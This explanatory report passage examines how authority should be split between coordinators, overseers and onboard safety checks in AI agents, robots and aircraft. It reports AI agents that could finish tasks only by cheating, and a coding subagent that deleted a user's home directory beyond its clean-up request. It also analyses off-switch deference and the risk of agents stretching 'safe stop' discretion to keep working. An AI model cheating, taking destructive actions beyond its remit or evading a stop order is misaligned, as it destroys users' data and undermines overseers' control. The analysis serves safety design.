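The incident is strong evidence against assuming that peers will keep each other within bounds, but there was no comparable group with an orchestrator, so it is weak evidence about whether one would have done better. The agents were also unusual because OpenAI had not designed them as a team and many had a task they could complete only by cheating. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, so its exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

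### The deleted home directory

That same month, an orchestrated team caused more ordinary damage. On 10 July, the AI investor Matt Shumer wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had "accidentally deleted almost ALL of my Mac's files". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that Shumer was using Codex in its Ultra mode for a clean-up task. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) explains that this mode lets Sol delegate work to other models. A subagent assigned to review work ran a command to delete the home directory, which holds a user's personal files, and destroyed most of them before Shumer stopped it.

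Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, investigated a handful of such reports and published an explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The deletions most often happened when users had given Codex full access, with the sandbox and Auto-review both off. The model tried to point HOME, the setting that holds the home directory's location, to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake", but OpenAI accepted that it should not happen even with the protections off, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

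Xu and colleagues present the case as an example of authority lost through delegation, but the public accounts support a narrower reading. Shumer had asked for a clean-up and not for this deletion, so the subagent exceeded the request. But nothing in Shumer's account, as the database summarises it, or in Sottiaux's explanation suggests that the orchestrator ordered the deletion or left out a limit. A single agent or a peer with the same access could have made the same mistake. The model itself may have contributed. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that OpenAI had found it slightly less reliable than GPT-5.5 at leaving protected data alone.

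Having an orchestrator did not protect the files, because nothing checked the subagent's command before it ran. A check like Source could have blocked the command as outside the scope of the clean-up, provided the software worked out which folder HOME referred to. According to Renascence, OpenAI changed Codex in August to verify what a deletion command will delete before running it. That check works the same way whether the command comes from an orchestrator, a subagent or an agent working alone.

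## Working out which side should win

A check that runs before every deletion will sometimes block one that the user wanted. Whether the check should override the agent that ordered the deletion depends on how often its blocks are correct, and on how much harm a wrongly blocked deletion does compared with a wrongly allowed one.

### When a veto is worth its cost

Take a single agent that can stop safely, such as a warehouse robot or a coding agent about to delete a folder. Its coordinator has ordered an action, and its onboard logic objects. Let p be the probability that the action is unsafe, H the cost of the harm and S the cost of stopping for nothing. Going ahead costs p × H on average, and refusing costs (1 − p) × S. Refusing is therefore cheaper when:

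p > S / (S + H)

If the harm would be 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the agent should refuse any action with more than a 1 percent chance of being unsafe.

The hard part is p, because it has to take account of the coordinator's approval as well as the onboard logic's objection. Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is unsafe. The onboard logic flags 95 percent of unsafe actions and 1 percent of safe ones, while the coordinator approves 10 percent of unsafe actions and 99 percent of safe ones. If their errors are independent, a million actions divide up like this:

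| | Unsafe actions | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| The onboard logic flags | 950 | 9,990 |
| The coordinator approves anyway | 95 | 9,890 |

Only 95 of the 9,985 disputes (last row) are over unsafe actions, or about 0.95 percent, so a veto is worthwhile only if the harm would be more than about 104 times as bad as a needless stop. If a needless stop wastes five minutes, the harm would have to be as bad as losing almost nine hours. Losing the only copy of a company's accounts is easily that bad, but losing a file that takes an hour to recreate is not.

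The coordinator's approval makes a large difference here, but only if the coordinator is selective. Without approval, a flagged action would be unsafe 8.7 percent of the time, and the break-even ratio would be about 10.5. If the coordinator approved 86 percent of unsafe actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did with dangerous commands, the ratio would be about 12, hardly different from the ratio without approval.

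Reducing false alarms strengthens the case for letting the onboard logic win more than catching more unsafe actions does. If the logic flagged only 0.1 percent of safe actions, 8.8 percent of disputes would involve unsafe actions and the ratio would fall from 104 to about 10. If it instead caught every unsafe action but still flagged 1 percent of safe ones, the ratio would fall only to 99.

A designer can also make needless stops less disruptive. A barrier filter that slows a robot slightly disrupts work less than a scanner that halts it. If a coding agent can pause and get an answer in 30 seconds instead of losing five minutes, the break-even harm in the example drops from nine hours to 52 minutes. All these figures depend on error rates measured on similar orders, and a language model's rates can shift easily, as the experiments with reworded requests showed.

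### When both sides make the same mistake

The calculation above multiplies the two error rates, which is right only if the coordinator and the onboard logic fail for unrelated reasons. If both rely on the same camera, dirt on the lens can mislead both. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. Applied to unsafe actions, with miss rates m₁ and m₂, it becomes:

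Both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the example, the coordinator misses 10 percent of unsafe actions and the onboard logic misses 5 percent. With no correlation, five of the 1,000 unsafe actions get past both. With a correlation of 0.25, 21 do. If the coordinator misses every action the onboard logic misses, 50 do. No precedence rule can help with these actions, because neither side objects.

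Shared misses also weaken the case for a veto in the disputes that remain. Of the 100 unsafe actions the coordinator approves, the onboard logic flags 95 if the errors are independent but only 50 in the worst case, which raises the break-even ratio from 104 to 198. Shared false alarms have the opposite effect. If the coordinator tends to reject the same safe actions that the onboard logic flags, fewer safe actions end up in dispute, so a disputed action is more likely to be unsafe.

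Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, a trend that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports. Adding more models may not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 answered correctly, but the vote often produced a wrong answer anyway.

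Buying the checker from a different company is an obvious but weak safeguard against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

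Another proposed test needs no answer key. Someone puts a claim and its opposite to each model separately, such as "this number is larger" and "this number is smaller". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The test misses models that are consistently wrong, which are probably more dangerous.

Gathering different evidence is likely to help more than consulting a different model. A second model that rereads the order to delete "old-reports" can only judge the same words, but a program that lists the folder's contents may find the accounts.

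### Two aircraft have to choose alike

A robot's veto works whatever other robots do. An airliner's response to a resolution advisory (RA) does not, so the threshold above cannot settle it. Suppose two aircraft are at almost the same altitude. TCAS has told A to climb and B to descend, but the controller has told A, and only A, to descend:

| | B descends, as its RA orders | B climbs |
|---|---|---|
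| A climbs, as its RA orders | They move apart | They may collide |
| A descends, as the controller orders | They may collide | They move apart |

Let q be the probability that B's crew obey their RA. If B's crew would climb when disobeying, then A's crew, whose RA is to climb, are in danger with probability 1 − q if they climb and q if they descend. Obeying the RA is therefore better whenever q is above one half. Assuming that B would climb is cautious, since few crews fly opposite to their RA. If B's crew would stay level instead, A can escape in either direction, and obeying the RA is better whenever q is above zero. B's crew also have no new order from the controller that might lead them to disobey their RA.

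If the controller has given both crews orders opposite to their RAs, each crew's best choice is to follow the controller if the other crew does, and its RA if the other crew follows its own. Game theorists call this a coordination game. A crew that knows only its own situation cannot work out which to follow.

In 2002 crews had good reason to be unsure whether other crews would follow procedure. David Learmount reported in *Flight International* that pilots from several European airlines and the Royal Air Force thought they would probably have followed the controller at Überlingen, as the Tupolev's crew did, although they knew their procedures required the opposite.

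A fixed rule to follow TCAS can be safer than letting each crew use its judgement, even though a crew might notice when an RA is wrong, because two crews using their judgement may choose differently. Suppose, again with invented figures, that following both RAs would fail in 2 percent of encounters and that following the controller would always work if both crews did it. Each crew decides separately which to trust and chooses correctly 90 percent of the time, meaning it trusts TCAS except in those 2 percent of encounters. The fixed rule fails in 2 percent of encounters. Judgement fails in 18 percent, nearly always because the crews choose differently. Judgement would do better only if each crew were wrong less than about 1 percent of the time.

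Two crews avoiding each other would do much better if they made the same mistakes, because their decisions would at least match. This differs from two checks on one robot, which should fail for different reasons. A shared rule gets the crews to decide in the same way. BFU similarly held, in the part of its findings reproduced in *Investigation Report May 2004*, that TCAS makes sense only if crews worldwide rely on it.

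Agents can also learn to coordinate their choices. *Collision Avoidance of Two Autonomous Quadcopters* (2016) describes two small drones that choose between altitudes by predicting each other's choice, without exchanging messages. A drone can hover while it works this out, although hovering drains its battery, but an airline crew with 35 seconds left cannot wait. Lee and Wolpert (2011), in *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters*, model each pilot as someone who guesses what the other will do, and cite experiments in which people typically think only one or two steps ahead ("they will probably climb, so I should descend"). If both crews know the same rule, they don't need to guess.

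### When the onboard logic is the danger

The case for obeying an RA depends on TCAS being right nearly all the time. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when onboard logic acts forcefully on bad information. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when a sensor reported a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) attributes the crashes to technical flaws, faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond, management failures at Boeing, and oversight failures at the FAA.

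MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and a single false reading could make it push the nose down again and again. The repeated pushes weren't further evidence of a problem, because they all came from the same bad reading. The crew were supposed to be the safeguard, but according to Courthouse News, Boeing's own test data showed that pilots could need more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault, while federal guidelines assumed four.

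The repair is a good model for limiting any onboard override. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required new software with these changes:

- MCAS needs readings from both sensors, and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time.
- It acts only once each time the sensors detect a high angle.
- It can never move the tail so far that the pilots cannot control the aircraft's pitch with the control column alone.
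- The crew see a warning when it has switched off.

Some commenters on the directive objected that MCAS could now be unavailable after one failure. The FAA replied that the aircraft can fly and land safely without it. A false activation of MCAS is therefore worse than no activation, so it should switch off when there is doubt. The opposite holds for the brakes on a warehouse truck, which should engage if the scanner fails.

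False alarms do most of their damage more slowly, by teaching the coordinator to override the onboard logic. Designers usually set alarm thresholds low to miss as little as possible, and *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that most alarms are then false. In the example of a million actions, the onboard logic wrongly flags only 1 percent of safe actions, yet 91 percent of its flags are false, as are 99 percent of the flags that the coordinator disputes. A coordinator that overrides the logic will therefore nearly always find that nothing bad happens.

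People do stop responding to warnings, though not always. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts in hospitals and found mainly negative effects in 30 of them. Staff ignored alarms and sometimes deliberately disabled them. The evidence from driving is more mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that drivers ignored unreliable warnings, but cites other simulator studies in which compliance hardly changed with the rate of false alarms.

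A designer should count this loss of trust as part of the harm done by a needless stop. If operators switch off the onboard logic half the time because it keeps interrupting them, its 95 percent detection rate effectively falls to 47.5 percent. A less sensitive version that catches 80 percent and stays switched on would prevent far more harm. Wording may also help preserve trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* suggests presenting volcano alerts as signs of raised risk instead of firm predictions, because people lose faith fastest in predictions that keep failing. Onboard logic could likewise report "this folder may hold the only copy" instead of just "unsafe". An RA cannot be so tentative, because the crew have to act on it within seconds.

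Someone might also cause false alarms on purpose. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, an advisory released on 21 January 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes two weaknesses in TCAS. One could let an attacker make false aircraft appear on a crew's display and possibly trigger unwanted RAs, and no fix was available. The other could stop TCAS from issuing RAs, but airlines can fix this one by upgrading the transponder or moving to ACAS X. The University of Genoa's *Serious vulnerabilities discovered in the anti-collision system of airliners* reports that researchers triggered false alerts in certified equipment. CISA knew of no attacks and judged them unlikely outside a laboratory.

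The advisory justifies fixing the equipment, but it is a poor reason for crews to doubt their RAs. A crew cannot tell a false RA from a real one in the time available. Obeying a false RA usually leads to an unnecessary climb or descent of a few hundred feet, while ignoring a real one can lead to a collision. This balance would change only if false RAs became common enough to endanger aircraft directly or to make crews stop responding.

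### Deferring to someone who can switch the agent off

So far the coordinator has wanted action and the onboard logic has wanted to prevent it. When the coordinator orders a stop, the agent has to decide whether to give up an action it considers safe. The best-known analysis of this choice is Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it. The robot wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is. Its gain from waiting is:

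Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

U is the action's value to the human, π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of that value, and E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. The first term is the value of waiting. The second is the value of the better alternative, either acting at once or switching off. Switching off is worth zero.

If the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones, Δ is never negative. The robot loses nothing by waiting, because the human stops it only when stopping is better. It gains something whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. A human who makes mistakes changes the answer, as these invented figures show. The action is worth either +10 or −30, and the human errs equally often in both directions:

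| What the robot believes | Act at once | Wait for a perfect human | Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time | Waiting pays if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of +10, 20% of −30 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 43% |
| 99% chance of +10, 1% of −30 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 3% |

An uncertain robot should wait even for a fairly unreliable human, but a confident one should act unless the human is almost perfect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car can drive there, but the toddler can't judge when to stop, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

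This reasoning is sound only if the robot's confidence is justified. Suppose it believes the second row but the first row is true. It acts at once and gets 2.0 on average, but it would have got 6.6 by waiting for the human who errs 10 percent of the time. An overconfident robot is therefore least willing to accept correction when it most needs it. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with too little confidence becomes less useful, so making it doubt everything is not a solution.

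The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption with an example about deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the deletion program is a legacy one, written for 1.0, or a modern one, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth zero:

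| | Legacy program | Modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks without revealing which program it has, the human should agree only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. They average 1.75 if the AI runs the legacy program without asking and asks only about the modern one. The AI can safely run the legacy program because its worst result is mild, and the human can now infer from being asked that the program is modern. If the AI could name the program, the human would approve only matching pairs and they would average 2.

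Garber and colleagues prove more generally that one side can decide alone if it knows everything relevant that the other knows, or if the other can tell it. Splitting authority makes most sense when each side has information that it cannot pass on in time, as with an air traffic controller and TCAS. For an orchestrator and a subagent, a fuller message is usually possible and often better than a cleverer precedence rule. However, partial improvements in information can backfire. In some versions of the game, the AI should defer less when the human has more information.

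*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice to a series of decisions, in which an AI learns when to act and when to ask. Real agents also make decisions in series, and each needless question adds to the fatigue seen in Anthropic's experiment.

### Whether an agent should ever refuse to stop

The arithmetic gives less support than one might expect to a rule many designers would adopt, that an agent may veto "go" but never "stop". An order to stop is no more likely to be right just because it is cautious. In the example of a million actions, the coordinator rejects 45 unsafe actions and 9,890 safe ones that the onboard logic would allow. Obeying those stops is worthwhile only if an unsafe action does about 220 times as much harm as a needless stop, twice the ratio for the onboard logic's veto. If the coordinator wrongly stopped only one safe action in 1,000, the ratio would be 22.

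Letting either side stop the agent gives the best protection, at a price:

| Who can stop an action | Unsafe actions that go ahead | Safe actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Only the coordinator | 100 | 9,990 |
| Only the onboard logic | 50 | 9,990 |
| Either of them | 5 | 19,880 |
| Only both together | 145 | 100 |

These counts assume that the two sides make errors independently. If both missed the same 50 unsafe actions, all 50 would go ahead even if either side could stop an action on its own.

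The better argument for always obeying a stop is that the agent's own estimate of the danger may be wrong. An agent that weighs each order to stop against its own confidence will ignore the order when it is confidently mistaken, like the overconfident robot in the Off-Switch Game. A fixed rule still works in that case. It is also easier to test, because engineers can check whether the agent stops without having to check its reasons. If the agent has a safe state, a mistaken or even forged stop mostly causes delay, so the agent can reasonably accept weaker proof of identity for an order to stop than for an order to go.

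Delay can also cause harm. Anyone able to forge stop orders could halt a whole fleet, and a halted taxi can block an ambulance. The stronger objection is that stopping can itself be dangerous, as when a car stops on a level crossing or inside Dresner and Stone's intersection. A coding agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave neither copy usable. In the air, an order to stop climbing can contradict an RA, and the crew should then keep following TCAS.

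The European Union's Machinery Regulation gives a machine's stop control priority over its start controls, and no operating mode may override the emergency stop. The emergency stop must halt the dangerous process without creating additional risks, and because this sometimes takes more than cutting the power, it may trigger protective movements where necessary. A machine does not need an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk.

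An agent could follow the same principle by treating "stop" as an order to reach the nearest safe state and start nothing new. It would have some say in how it stops but could not refuse to stop. The car would clear the crossing and then halt. The coding agent would finish or undo the current step of the database move, then wait.

That discretion is also a loophole, because an agent trying to finish its task can always justify one more step as necessary for safety. Designers can narrow it by listing in advance which steps an agent may complete after a stop order, and by limiting how long or how far it may continue. The agent should immediately acknowledge the order and report what it still has to do, so that the coordinator does not assume it has already stopped.

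Two more rules in the Machinery Regulation apply well to AI agents. Where machines work together, a stop control must also be able to stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. For an orchestrator, that means also cancelling the subagents that its own subagents have started. Releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it. A coding agent should likewise wait for a new instruction after the user lifts a stop, because the files may have changed while it was stopped.
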